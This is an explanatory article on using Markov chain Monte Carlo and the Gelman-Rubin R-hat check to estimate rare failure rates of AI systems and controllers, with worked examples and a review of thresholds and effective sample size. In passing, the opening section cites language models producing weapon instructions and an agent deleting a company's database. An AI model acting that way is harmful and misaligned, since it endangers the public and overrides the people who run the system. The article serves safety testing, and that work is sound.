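# When to trust the Gelman-Rubin check in Markov chain estimates of AI failure rates

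## Why rare AI failures are estimated with Markov chains

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods sample from a probability distribution by taking a random walk. Statisticians use them mostly to fit models to data. Engineers who test AI systems use them to collect failures that ordinary testing would almost never find, by restricting the random walk to failing cases. They can then estimate from these walks how often the system fails. If a walk is too short or explores only some of the failures, the estimated failure rate can be badly wrong. The usual safeguard is the Gelman-Rubin statistic, written R-hat, which compares several walks and is near 1 when they agree.

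An aircraft collision-avoidance program fails when an unlucky run of gusts, sensor errors and pilot actions ends in a collision. A language model fails when it writes out instructions for a weapon, or when an agent built on it deletes a company's database. Mature systems seldom fail in these ways, but they run very often. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that at a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output means about one harmful output a day. They also measured how much a quick test can miss. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large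 Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect that events nobody observed during development will turn up regularly at the larger scale of public use.

### The failure probability and the failure distribution

Let x stand for everything that varies from one trial to the next, and let p(x) be the input distribution, which gives the probability (or probability density) of each x. For a controller, x is usually the whole sequence of disturbances in a simulated run. For a language model, x can be a prompt that the tester draws at random, or the text that the model generates in answer to a fixed prompt, which varies because the model picks each word partly by chance. In *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2025) assume that x can include all the randomness in a trial, so that the same x always produces the same outcome.

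The failure indicator f(x) equals 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. The failure probability, or failure rate, is the average of f over the input distribution:

μ = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx

For discrete inputs such as text, a sum replaces the integral. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes estimating the failure probability μ from two easier tasks, finding any failing input and finding the most likely one. An engineer repairing a system may need only an example of a failure, but a regulator deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable needs μ. Finding the most likely failure doesn't show the combined probability of all the others.

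The failure probability depends on both the system and the input distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to help generate random prompts, and the failure probabilities they obtain for the same system change when they use a different model for this step. They therefore present their results as controlled comparisons between models and make no claim about how often the failures occur among real users.

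Alongside μ stands the failure distribution:

π(x) = f(x) p(x) / μ

The failure distribution is the input distribution with every harmless input removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. It describes what failures look like and how they divide among different kinds. A failure mode is a group of similar failing inputs, separated from other failing inputs by a region that a random walk rarely or never visits.

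### Why direct sampling breaks down

The obvious way to estimate μ is to draw N inputs from p(x), run the system on each and divide the number of failures by N. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) points out an advantage of this method, which is that its accuracy does not depend on the shape of the failing region or the number of dimensions of x. Whether the failures form one cluster or fifty scattered ones, independent draws will land in each cluster in proportion to its probability.

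The trouble is the cost. A single trial gives 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is μ(1 − μ), and the average of N independent trials has variance μ(1 − μ)/N. Divide the square root of that by μ and the result is the relative error δ:

δ = √( (1 − μ) / (N μ) )

Solving for N gives

N = (1 − μ) / (μ δ²) ≈ 1 / (μ δ²)

For a relative error of 10% (δ = 0.1), N is about 100/μ, because the tester needs to see roughly 100 failures whatever the failure rate, and each takes 1/μ trials on average.

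In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) put the number of trials needed to estimate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in language model outputs by simple random sampling at about 10¹¹. They timed GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters and is tiny by present standards, at 0.0046 seconds for a sequence of ten tokens (words or pieces of words). At that speed, 10¹¹ sequences would take one graphics processor more than fourteen years.

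With fewer trials, the typical result is no failures. In an example from *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015), the failure probability is 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰, and 30,000 direct draws have about four chances in a million of containing a failure. A run with no failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If a system fails with probability μ, the chance of N clean trials is (1 − μ)ᴺ, which drops below 5% once μ exceeds about 3/N. A million clean trials therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate above three in a million, but they cannot distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a trillion. In a blog post on validating autonomous systems, the Stanford AI Lab says it is an open problem how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found.

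More realistic test data do not remove the limit. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model and counting the bad responses. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), uses about 1.3 million conversations. A sample of that size would contain six or seven cases of a 1-in-200,000 behaviour, for a relative error near 40%. Reducing the error to 10% would take 20 million. The paper gives a coarser threshold of about 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000, for detecting a new kind of misaligned behaviour rather than measuring a known one.

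### The two-tail example

Consider a system with a single disturbance x, which follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). It might be the crosswind on a landing aircraft, in suitable units. The system fails when x exceeds 4, because the aircraft leaves the runway on one side, and when x falls below −4.2, because it leaves on the other. The upper tail has probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ and the lower tail 1.33 × 10⁻⁵, so

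μ = 4.50 × 10⁻⁵

The upper and lower tails, each a failure mode, therefore hold about 70% and 30% of the probability in the failure distribution, respectively.

Estimating the failure rate to within about 10% by direct sampling would take about 2.2 million trials. If one simulated landing takes a second, they would take 26 days to run. They would yield about a hundred failures, some 70 in the upper tail and 30 in the lower, and the chance of missing the lower tail altogether would be around one in 10¹³.

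The example also shows that μ depends heavily on p(x), and no sampling method can correct an error in p(x). If the true standard deviation of the crosswind is 1.1 instead of 1, μ rises to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, more than four times as high, with no change to the aircraft or its controller.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is the classical way to cut the number of trials. The tester draws inputs from another distribution q(x), the proposal, under which failures are common, and multiplies each failure by the weight p(x)/q(x) to correct for the change of distribution. The average of the weighted results is an unbiased estimate of μ as long as q covers every failing input. Beck and Zuev show that the best q is the failure distribution. Every weight would then equal μ and one draw would give the exact answer, but nobody can compute those weights without already knowing μ. Practical proposals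 are therefore approximations, and their errors can go unnoticed. Suppose the tester in the two-tail example knows only about the upper tail and draws from a normal distribution centred on 4. About 450 draws are enough to estimate the upper tail's probability to within 10%, several thousand times fewer than plain sampling needs. But a draw below −4.2 now has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, so in practice none appears, and the tester reports 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, which is 30% too low, with a small error bar. The estimate is still unbiased in theory, because the missing draw would carry a weight of more than ten billion. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage. The danger grows with the number of dimensions, and Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, judge that existing importance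 samplers do not scale to systems that make long sequences of decisions in large state spaces.

### The Metropolis algorithm

A Markov chain is a random process in which each state depends only on the one before it. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods build a chain whose long-run distribution is a chosen target distribution, here the failure distribution π(x). The simplest such method a tester can apply to failures is random-walk Metropolis, which dates from 1953.

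The chain starts at an input x that makes the system fail. The tester adds a random displacement to x to get a candidate x′. The displacement comes from a symmetric distribution, for instance a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a move from x to x′ is exactly as likely a proposal as a move from x′ to x. Next comes the acceptance ratio, the target probability of the candidate over that of the current state:

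π(x′) / π(x) = ( f(x′) p(x′) / μ ) / ( f(x) p(x) / μ ) = f(x′) p(x′) / ( f(x) p(x) )

The unknown μ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. If the ratio is 1 or more, the chain moves to x′. If the ratio is less than 1, the chain moves to x′ with probability equal to the ratio. Otherwise it stays at x, and the tester records x again. Then the procedure repeats.

Since the current x is always a failure, f(x) is 1 and the rule simplifies. If the system does not fail on the candidate x′, the chain stays at x. If the system fails, the chain moves to x′ with probability p(x′)/p(x), or with certainty when x′ is likelier than x. Suppose the chain is at 4.1 in the two-tail example. The system does not fail at 3.7, so the chain would stay at 4.1 if that were the candidate. The system fails at 4.05, which is likelier than 4.1, so the chain would always move there. The system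 also fails at 4.5, but 4.5 has only 0.18 times the density of 4.1, so the chain would move there 18% of the time.

Only the proposal has to change with the kind of input. For text, Dorman and colleagues cut a passage at a random point and have the language model generate a new ending. Eshra and colleagues slightly change the random numbers used to build each prompt. Both then accept or reject the result with a Metropolis-style rule, though their intermediate targets are looser than the failure distribution.

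For any two failing inputs a and b, with b the less likely, the chain is as likely to propose moving from a to b as from b to a. It accepts every proposed move from b to a, but only a fraction π(b)/π(a) of those from a to b. If the chain spends time at a and b in proportion to π(a) and π(b), it is at a more often by a factor of π(a)/π(b). This exactly offsets the lower acceptance rate, so the chain moves equally often in both directions. A chain that has reached the failure distribution therefore stays in it, and a chain that starts elsewhere approaches it, provided that it can get from any failing region to any other.

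A chain can take time to reach the typical failures. Suppose the first failure the tester finds is x = 7, a gust about fifteen million times less likely than a gust of 4. The chain's early states reflect that unusual starting point. In one dimension, the chain moves close to 4 within about ten steps, and the tester discards those steps as burn-in. Real systems can need a far longer burn-in. Lipkis and Agogino warn that a chain may not converge at all if it starts too far from the bulk of the failure distribution. They also note that it must start from a failing input, which has to be found by other means. They use reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure and start the chain there.

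A chain's mixing is how quickly it moves through all the regions its target covers. If a chain mixes well, its states soon stop depending on where it started. Successive states still resemble one another, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent draws. But every state is a failure, while direct sampling needs about 22,000 trials to find one.

### A chain that stays in one tail

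A Metropolis chain started at x = 4.1, with steps of standard deviation 1, accepts about 17% of its candidates and moves around the upper tail. The average of its states settles near 4.23, the correct average for failures in that tail, and nothing in the chain's record suggests a problem.

The chain has no practical way of reaching the other tail. Every candidate between −4.2 and 4 is harmless, so the chain rejects it and can cross the gap only in a single step of at least 8.2 units. Even from the edge of its tail, a normal displacement with standard deviation 1 crosses the gap with probability 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the probability is lower from further out. At a million steps per second, the average wait would exceed 260 years. Convergence is still guaranteed in the long run because the probability of crossing is not zero, but on any feasible run the chain puts all the failures in the upper tail,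 although 30% of the failure distribution lies in the lower one. A chain that starts below −4.2 puts them all in the lower tail.

Longer steps would help in this example. With a standard deviation of 8, a chain at 4 crosses to the lower tail about once in 350 steps. But choosing 8 requires knowing that there is a second tail and roughly how far away it is. Inputs to real systems also have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where a long step in a random direction nearly always lands on a harmless input, so the chain doesn't move. Beck and Zuev note that very short and very long steps both tend to make successive states more alike, and that finding the best length is hard for almost every MCMC method.

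With enough independent draws, direct sampling finds every failure mode in proportion to its probability. A Metropolis chain lacks this guarantee because it samples only the modes it can reach from its starting point. The failure rate μ also cancels out of the acceptance ratio, so estimating it from the chain's samples takes a further step.

When the two tails are written out as formulas, anyone can see what the chain has missed, but the tester of a real system has only the finished chains. A check on those chains, such as R-hat, may not reveal that part of the failure distribution is missing. Yang and colleagues used score-guided Markov chains to look for rare tokens in the output of GPT-2 Small. The chains found none of the three rarest, and the estimate for each was zero. They warn that chains can miss a failure altogether in this way even when R-hat is at or below 1.1, a common pass mark.

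## How the Gelman-Rubin statistic is computed

The output of a single chain doesn't show whether it is stuck in one tail, so the natural check is to run several chains from different starting points and see whether they agree. *Inference from Iterative Simulation Using Multiple Sequences* (Gelman and Rubin, 1992) turned that comparison into the R-hat statistic. Gelman and Rubin wanted a simple method for researchers who fit statistical models and have little interest in the theory of Markov chains.

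Many statisticians at the time ran one long chain and checked it for problems. In *Accuracy of Sample Based Approaches* (1992), a comment on one such method, Gelman and Rubin objected that long-range dependence can go completely undetected in a single chain, even when the target distribution has only one peak. Gelman's *Inference and Monitoring Convergence* gives an example from a model of how a chemical moves through the body. Two chains of 1,000 steps each looked well behaved alone, but comparing them showed clearly that they occupied different ranges.

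### The 1992 recipe

R-hat applies to one monitored quantity at a time, a single number θ computed from each draw. In the two-tail example θ could be the crosswind itself. For a simulated near-miss it could be the smallest distance between the two aircraft. The recipe for m chains has five steps:

1. Choose m starting points that are overdispersed, meaning more widely spread than the target distribution. Run a chain of 2n steps from each and discard the first n as burn-in.
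2. For each chain i, compute the mean θ̄ᵢ and the variance sᵢ² of its n remaining draws. The average of the m variances is the within-chain variance, W.
3. Compute the between-chain variance, B, from the chain means and their overall average θ̄: B = n/(m − 1) × Σ(θ̄ᵢ − θ̄)²
4. Combine the two into a pooled estimate of the target's variance: V = (n − 1)W/n + B/n
5. Take the square root of the ratio: R-hat = √(V/W)

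B/n is the sample variance of the m chain means. The factor n in B puts it on the same scale as W. If the draws were independent, the mean of n draws would have 1/n the variance of a single draw, so B and W would both estimate the variance of the target distribution.

The weights in step 4 come from an identity that Vats and Knudson (2018), in *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic*, set out. Let σ² be the target's true variance. In a chain that has already reached its target, the expected value of sᵢ² is

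E(sᵢ²) = n/(n − 1) × (σ² − Var(θ̄ᵢ))

A chain's own variance is therefore too small on average, because it leaves out how much the chain's mean varies between runs. Rearranging gives σ² = (n − 1)/n × E(sᵢ²) + Var(θ̄ᵢ). W estimates E(sᵢ²) and B/n estimates Var(θ̄ᵢ), so V is an unbiased estimate of σ² when the starting points come from the target distribution.

Before convergence, W underestimates the true variance σ² and V overestimates it. Each chain has covered only part of the target, so its draws vary too little. The chain means still depend on the starting points, which are further apart than draws from the target would be, and this inflates B/n and therefore V. As the chains lengthen, the effect of the starting points fades, both estimates approach σ², and R-hat falls towards 1. In Gelman's example, the square root of V was about 2.5 and the square root of W about 0.5, so R-hat was about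 5. He took this as a warning that the interval estimates might shrink by as much as a factor of five once the chains converged.

If the chains start too close together, V can be too small as well, and R-hat can be near 1 long before the chains have covered the target. Gelman advises first locating the target's peaks with an optimisation method, then starting at least one chain at each. For a chain restricted to failures, that means finding failing inputs of different kinds before sampling begins.

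Gelman and Rubin's formula also contained two corrections for having only a few chains. It added a further B/(mn) to V, and it multiplied the ratio by d/(d − 2), where d is the estimated degrees of freedom of a Student t distribution (a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal). Brooks and Gelman (1998), in *General Methods for Monitoring Convergence of Iterative Simulations*, found that this factor was wrong. It becomes infinite or negative when the chains mix so slowly that d is 2 or less. They replaced it with (d + 3)/(d + 1), which stays positive and is close to 1 at convergence. Vats and Knudson note that Stan, a program for fitting statistical models, has dropped both corrections, while the R package coda keeps the original expression. The manual page for Stata's *bayesstats grubin* command gives the version with Brooks and Gelman's factor.

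### Four chains in two places

Suppose the target has two equal peaks, each with variance 1, centred at −5 and 5. Its total variance is 26, of which 1 comes from the spread within each peak and 25 from the distance between the peaks. If four long chains each explore one peak thoroughly and never cross to the other, W is 1 regardless of which peak each chain is in.

With two chains at each peak, the chain means are −5, −5, 5 and 5, which average 0. The squared deviations add up to 100, and dividing by m − 1 = 3 gives B/n = 33.3. V is then about 34.3, and R-hat is √34.3, or about 5.9.

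With three chains at −5 and one at 5, the average is −2.5. The squared deviations are 6.25 for each of the first three chains and 56.25 for the fourth, which add up to 75. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of chains, gives a B/n of 25. V is then about 26 and R-hat is about 5.1.

When all four chains are at −5, their means differ only by chance, so B/n is close to zero and V and R-hat are both about 1.

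If the four starting points were random draws from the target, the two-and-two split would occur with probability 3/8, the three-to-one split with probability 1/2 and the four-to-none split with probability 1/8. Averaging V over these cases gives 0.375 × 34.3 + 0.5 × 26 + 0.125 × 1 = 26, the correct variance. V is unbiased, but in one run out of eight it is 26 times too small and R-hat does not detect that the chains have missed half the target. Placing the starting points deliberately far apart is meant to prevent this.

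R-hat measures the distance between chains relative to the spread within them, so narrow peaks give larger values. In the crosswind example, the failures in each tail have a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the centres of the tails are 8.6 apart. Two chains in each tail would give an R-hat of about 24.

### Splitting, ranking and folding

The 1992 formula compares chain means, so it can't detect a fault that leaves the means equal. If every chain starts in the same remote region and drifts slowly in the same direction, their means are equal although none has settled. Gelman and colleagues dealt with this in the 2013 edition of their textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* by cutting each chain in half and treating the halves as separate chains. Suppose four chains all rise steadily from 0 to 10, with random variation of variance 1 around the trend. Each has a mean of 5, and the unsplit R-hat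 is about 1. Splitting gives eight half-chains, four with a mean of 2.5 and four with a mean of 7.5, so W is 3.1, B/n is 7.1 and R-hat is 1.8.

In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) found two more faults that splitting does not fix. The paper began as a write-up of how Stan already computed R-hat. In the blog post *Maybe it's time to let the old ways die*, Simpson (2019) recounts that his co-author Aki Vehtari ran some quick simulations to fill out the results and found cases where the statistic failed.

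One fault of R-hat is that it can miss differences between chains when the distribution has heavy tails, meaning that very extreme values turn up fairly often. R-hat is built from variances, and a few extreme draws can dominate a variance. Suppose one of four chains is centred two units away from the other three. The shift adds 1 to B/n. But a single draw of 1,000 in a chain of 1,000 draws adds about 1,000 to that chain's variance and 250 to W, so R-hat is within a few thousandths of 1. For a distribution such as the Cauchy, whose variance is infinite, such extreme draws keep occurring however long the chains run.

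Vehtari and colleagues tested this with four chains of 1,000 draws each from a Cauchy distribution, with one chain shifted by two units, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. The split R-hat was well under 1.1 every time. As a remedy, they pool the draws from all the chains, rank them from smallest to largest, and replace each draw with the standard normal value that corresponds to its rank. The smallest of 4,000 draws becomes about −3.6, however extreme it was. The split R-hat computed on these new values does detect the shifted chain. Unlike the older version, it also gives the same result for a quantity and its logarithm, because taking logarithms leaves the ranks unchanged.

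The other fault is that split R-hat can miss chains with the same centre but different spreads, which can happen when one chain is stuck near the middle of the target. Vehtari and colleagues again used four chains of 1,000 draws and 1,000 repetitions, but with a normal target and a mild correlation (0.3) between successive draws. They gave one chain a third of the variance of the others. Split R-hat was again well under 1.1 throughout. Ranking the draws does not fix this on its own, because the narrower chain's ranks are still centred in the same place as the others'.

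The remedy here is folding, which replaces each draw with its distance from the median of all the draws:

ζ = |θ − median(θ)|

When a chain has too little spread, its folded values, which are distances from the median, are too small on average. R-hat can therefore measure a difference in spread as a difference in means. Vehtari and colleagues compute the rank-normalised split R-hat on both the original and the folded draws, and report the larger result. According to Simpson, the old R-hat checked the mean, while the new one checks the median and the typical distance from it.

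The revisions also change how large R-hat gets when chains disagree. The values below are for the four-chain example, with long chains and no random variation in the means or variances.

| Version of R-hat | Two chains at each peak | Three and one | All four at one peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic formula, √(V/W) | 5.9 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| With the corrections for few chains, as in Stata | 8.0 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
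| Split | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Split, rank-normalised and folded | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The values in the last row are much lower because ranks depend only on the order of the draws, not on the distances between them. Moving the peaks from ±5 to ±500 would multiply the basic R-hat by about 100 but leave the rank-normalised one at 1.7. An R-hat of 1.7 from current software can therefore mean that the chains do not overlap at all, and it is not comparable with a value from an older program.

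### Monitoring several quantities together

A draw usually contains many numbers, and computing R-hat for each of them separately can miss a problem that appears only in a combination. Brooks and Gelman therefore proposed a multivariate version. W and V become covariance matrices, which record how every pair of quantities varies together, and the statistic looks for the weighted sum of the quantities on which the chains disagree most. With a as the vector of weights, it is

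R² = max over a of (aᵀVa)/(aᵀWa) = (n − 1)/n + (m + 1)/m × λ

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of W⁻¹B/n. The factor (m + 1)/m reflects the additional B/(mn) in the original formula. Each quantity is itself a weighted sum, with weight 1 on itself and 0 on the rest, so the multivariate R-hat is never smaller than the largest of the separate ones.

Brooks and Gelman give an example of a model with two unknowns in which the data depend only on their sum. The R-hat for the sum indicated convergence immediately. But after 200 steps the chains for the two unknowns had plainly not converged, and the sum did not reach its correct distribution until they had. The multivariate R-hat, computed on the sum and one of the unknowns, stayed high. Brooks and Gelman advise against monitoring only the quantities of interest, such as the sum here.

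They also applied it to a pharmacokinetic model with 141 parameters, using five chains of 100,000 steps. The R-hat for each parameter ended below 1.2, but the multivariate R-hat was considerably larger. To test whether the number of parameters alone could explain the difference, they repeated the calculation on sets of independent normal draws with 141 dimensions and got values no higher than 1.3. They concluded that large multivariate values generally indicate real problems in combinations of the parameters.

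Vats and Knudson think Brooks and Gelman's multivariate version is too strict, and suspect that this is why few people use it. It measures only the direction in which the chains disagree most, and the disagreement there can be far greater than for any single quantity. They prefer a geometric mean of the eigenvalues, which takes every direction into account. When they fitted a ten-coefficient model to data on Titanic passengers, their version gave values close to the ten separate R-hats, while Brooks and Gelman's gave much higher ones. The stricter version has an advantage for failure sampling, because an average over many directions can dilute a disagreement confined to one.

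### How the threshold fell from 1.2 to 1.01

R-hat is never exactly 1 in practice, so the user has to choose a cutoff. In the 1990s Gelman ran his chains until every R-hat was below 1.1 or 1.2. An R-hat of 1.2 suggested that the current intervals might be about 20% wider than they would be after convergence, and running the chains longer for such a small gain seemed hardly worthwhile.

Brooks and Gelman tested the 1.2 guideline on a heavy-tailed target in five dimensions. They ran ten chains of 2,000 steps, repeated this 100 times, and compared the width of the 80% interval for one coordinate with the true width. R-hat was below 1.2 in 54 of the runs, but in eight of these the interval was more than 1.2 times the true width. With a threshold of 1.1, only 21 runs passed, and 20 of them had intervals less than 1.1 times the true width. The test counted only overly wide intervals as errors,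 although some intervals were as narrow as 0.6 times the true width.

In another example from the same paper, Brooks and Gelman used five chains to fit a model of survival times to data on mice. Between about 800 and 1,300 steps, R-hat for one parameter fell rapidly below 1.1, even though all five chains had been exploring the same part of the target. One chain moved into the rest at step 1,300, and the others had done so by step 2,500. An interval computed after 1,000 steps that should have contained 90% of the target contained about 80%. V and W were both still rising while R-hat was falling, so Brooks and Gelman recommend plotting the two separately and waiting until both have levelled off at the same value.

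By 2004 the standard advice was a cutoff of 1.1. The second edition of *Bayesian Data Analysis*, as Vats and Knudson quote it, called values below 1.1 acceptable "for most examples" but added that a final analysis of a critical problem might need more precision. Vats and Knudson sampled 100 papers from 2017 that cited Gelman and Rubin. The most common cutoff was 1.1, which 43 papers used, while ten used a higher one, twelve used 1.01 and eleven used 1.05.

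Vats and Knudson argue that a threshold of 1.1 is much too high. By their calculation, it corresponds to only about five independent draws per chain, too few to estimate a mean with any confidence. They also ran three short chains on a simple bell-shaped target, keeping 75 draws from each. R-hat was 1.0053, although the distribution of the draws was far from the target. They would set the threshold according to the precision the user needs, which gives about 1.001 for three chains and a fairly ordinary level of precision.

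Vehtari and colleagues chose a threshold of 1.01 for two reasons. The first is that the old interpretation of R-hat does not hold in general. Gelman and Rubin assumed that the variance between chains would shrink steadily as the chains ran. But if all the chains first move to the centre of the target and only later spread out, the variance between them falls and then rises again. R-hat can therefore dip below 1.1 well before convergence, and Vehtari and colleagues found that it dips below 1.01 much less often. The second reason comes from simulations in which they introduced faults of varying size into four chains of normally distributed draws.

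| Fault | Smallest fault detected at 1.01 | Smallest fault detected at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All chains share a steady drift | Drift makes up 2% of the total variance | Drift makes up 30% of the total variance |
| One chain has a different centre | Shift of one third of a standard deviation | Shift of one standard deviation |
| One chain has too little spread (folded version) | Standard deviation three quarters of the others' | Standard deviation one quarter of the others' |

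The four-chain example is similar. If two chains stay at each centre and the centres move closer together, the basic R-hat falls to 1.2 when the centres are 1.15 standard deviations apart, to 1.1 at 0.79 and to 1.01 at 0.25. The choice of threshold hardly matters when chains are divided between widely separated failure modes, because every version of R-hat is then far above all three thresholds. A stricter threshold helps detect smaller differences between chains, such as when chains move between modes but have not yet done so often enough to give similar estimates of each mode's probability.

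The short run with an R-hat of 1.0053 would pass at 1.01 too, but Vehtari and colleagues would exclude it because it had only 225 draws in total. They rely on R-hat only when the effective sample size, the number of independent draws equivalent to the correlated ones, is above 400. Simpson compares R-hat to the fuel light in a car and the effective sample size to the fuel gauge. If the light is on, the driver needs petrol, and if it is off, the driver should still look at the gauge. He calls the 1.01 threshold "fairly arbitrary", a number slightly larger than one.

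Even the co-authors don't apply the threshold uniformly. In the comments on Simpson's post, Gelman writes that he tells his students R-hat values below 1.1 are fine, as long as they also test the program on simulated data and check how well the model fits. He also insists that R-hat was never meant as a hypothesis test, and he dislikes describing convergence as something that has either happened or not.

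Textbooks and applied papers still differ on the threshold. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives 1.1 as the usual criterion and 1.05 as the stricter one, and *A Practical Framework for Sensitivity Analysis in Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) uses 1.05. The threshold of 1.1 that Yang and colleagues mention in connection with language models is the older convention, and a tester who adopts it accepts the figures in the right-hand column of the table above.

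### Quantities that never vary

If every draw in every chain gives the same value, W and B are both zero and R-hat is 0/0. If each chain is constant but at a different value, W is zero, B is positive and R-hat is infinite. *Beyond Application End-Point Results* (2020), a study of specialised hardware for running Markov chains, uses its own rule, which counts a quantity as converged in the first case and not converged in the second.

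According to *Rhat convergence diagnostic*, a documentation page for the posterior package in the statistical programming language R, the current function returns NA, the code for a missing value, whenever all the draws in any one chain are identical. It does so because identical draws could come from either a quantity that is constant by definition or a stuck sampler. The correlation of a variable with itself, for example, is always 1, so it should never change within a chain. Some earlier code returned a number instead. In *Neff, Rhat for constant looks strange*, a thread on the Stan forum, a user reports R-hats of 0.9996666 for quantities that were constant by design. That value would pass any threshold, even if the chain had failed to move.

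Quantities can easily be constant in failure sampling. The failure indicator f(x), for instance, is 1 at every draw of a Metropolis chain restricted to failures. Its R-hat would be NA even for a perfect sampler, so f(x) is useless for monitoring these chains. An indicator of which failure mode a draw belongs to can be useful, but its R-hat can also be NA. In the two-tail example, the indicator could be 1 for the upper tail and 0 for the lower. R-hat works normally if the chains cross between the tails. If two chains stay in the upper tail and two in the lower, the indicator is constant within every chain and the posterior package returns NA, although the chains disagree completely. It also returns NA if all four chains stay in the upper tail. A tester who gets NA for such an indicator should look at its value in each chain, and a script that flags R-hats above 1.01 must also treat NA as a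 failed check.

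## Effective sample size and the error it measures

An R-hat near 1 means the chains agree, but it doesn't give the error of an average over their draws. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, a paper on how many digits of such an average to trust, points out that neither of the variances in R-hat, V and W, measures how much the average would change if someone ran the chains again. Calculating this error requires the effective sample size (ESS), the number of independent draws that would estimate a given quantity as precisely as the correlated draws do.

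### From autocorrelation to effective sample size

Consider one chain of n draws that has already reached its target, and a monitored quantity θ with variance σ² under the target. The autocorrelation at lag t, written ρₜ, is the correlation between θ at one step and θ at t steps later. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* derives ESS from the variance of the chain's average, θ̄. That variance is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of draws, divided by n². Each draw paired with itself contributes σ². For each lag t there are 2(n − t) pairs of draws t steps apart, and each contributes σ²ρₜ. Adding these up gives

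Var(θ̄) = (σ²/n) × (1 + 2 Σ (1 − t/n) ρₜ)

where the sum runs over all lags from 1 to n − 1. In a long chain, ρₜ dies out while t/n is still close to zero, so the factor (1 − t/n) makes almost no difference. The average of ESS independent draws would have variance σ²/ESS. Setting the two variances equal gives

ESS = n / (1 + 2 Σ ρₜ)

The standard error of the average, called the Monte Carlo standard error, is then σ/√ESS.

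Suppose draws t steps apart have correlation ρₜ = 0.98ᵗ. The autocorrelations add up to 0.98/0.02 = 49, so the denominator is 1 + 2 × 49 = 99. A chain of 10,000 draws then estimates the mean as precisely as about 101 independent draws. Its standard error is about 0.1σ, about ten times what 10,000 independent draws would give. The denominator would be 19 if successive draws had a correlation of 0.9, and 199 if they had a correlation of 0.99.

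In the crosswind example, about 14 draws of the crosswind from the Metropolis chain in the upper tail equal one independent draw, so 10,000 draws equal about 700 independent ones.

The derivation assumes that the chain has already reached its target distribution. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) therefore lists as a limitation that ESS does not reflect how many steps the chain needs to get there, which is the burn-in problem.

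### Estimating it from finished chains

The true autocorrelations of a real chain are unknown, so software estimates them from the draws. The estimates at long lags are mostly noise, and the software has to stop the sum before that noise dominates it. It can't sum over every lag because the usual estimates always add up to exactly −1/2, whatever the chain, which makes the denominator of the effective sample size zero.

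*The No-U-Turn Sampler* (2011), which introduced Stan's default method, stops adding autocorrelations when the estimate first falls below 0.05. In the 0.98 example, that would leave out enough of the sum to make the ESS about 5% too high. Vehtari and colleagues use a rule that Charles Geyer proposed in 1992, which adds the autocorrelations in pairs (lags 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on). For the usual kinds of chain, the true pair sums are always positive and never increase. The rule therefore stops at the first pair whose estimated sum is not positive, and it lowers any pair sum that exceeds an earlier one to match it.

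A chain stuck in one mode gives a misleadingly high ESS, because its autocorrelations describe only the movement within that mode. Vehtari and colleagues therefore combine the chains before summing:

ρₜ = 1 − (W − average of sᵢ²ρₜ,ᵢ) / V

Here ρₜ,ᵢ is the autocorrelation within chain i, and sᵢ², W and V are the variances from the R-hat formula. If the chains agree, V is close to W and the formula gives roughly the average of the chains' autocorrelations. If they disagree, V is larger than W, and the combined autocorrelation stays at 1 − W/V, which equals 1 − 1/R-hat², once the correlation within each chain has fallen to zero.

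In the four-chain example with two chains at each peak, the combined autocorrelation is about 0.97 at every lag. The sum of the autocorrelations then grows in proportion to the length of the chains, so the ESS stays at about 2 for whole chains, or about 4 when the software splits each chain in half, even with a million draws. Vehtari and colleagues note that the ESS of chains stuck in different modes is close to the number of modes found, and that a tester can use this to detect multiple modes. The R package coda instead adds up the ESS of each chain, so it would report a high total in this example. The combined formula also gives a high ESS if all four chains are at the same peak.

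When successive draws tend to fall on opposite sides of the mean, some autocorrelations are negative and the ESS can exceed the number of draws. Stan's default sampler often produces such chains on bell-shaped targets, though the ESS seldom exceeds the number of draws for both the mean and the variance. Vehtari and colleagues cap the ESS estimate at about 14,400 for 4,000 draws.

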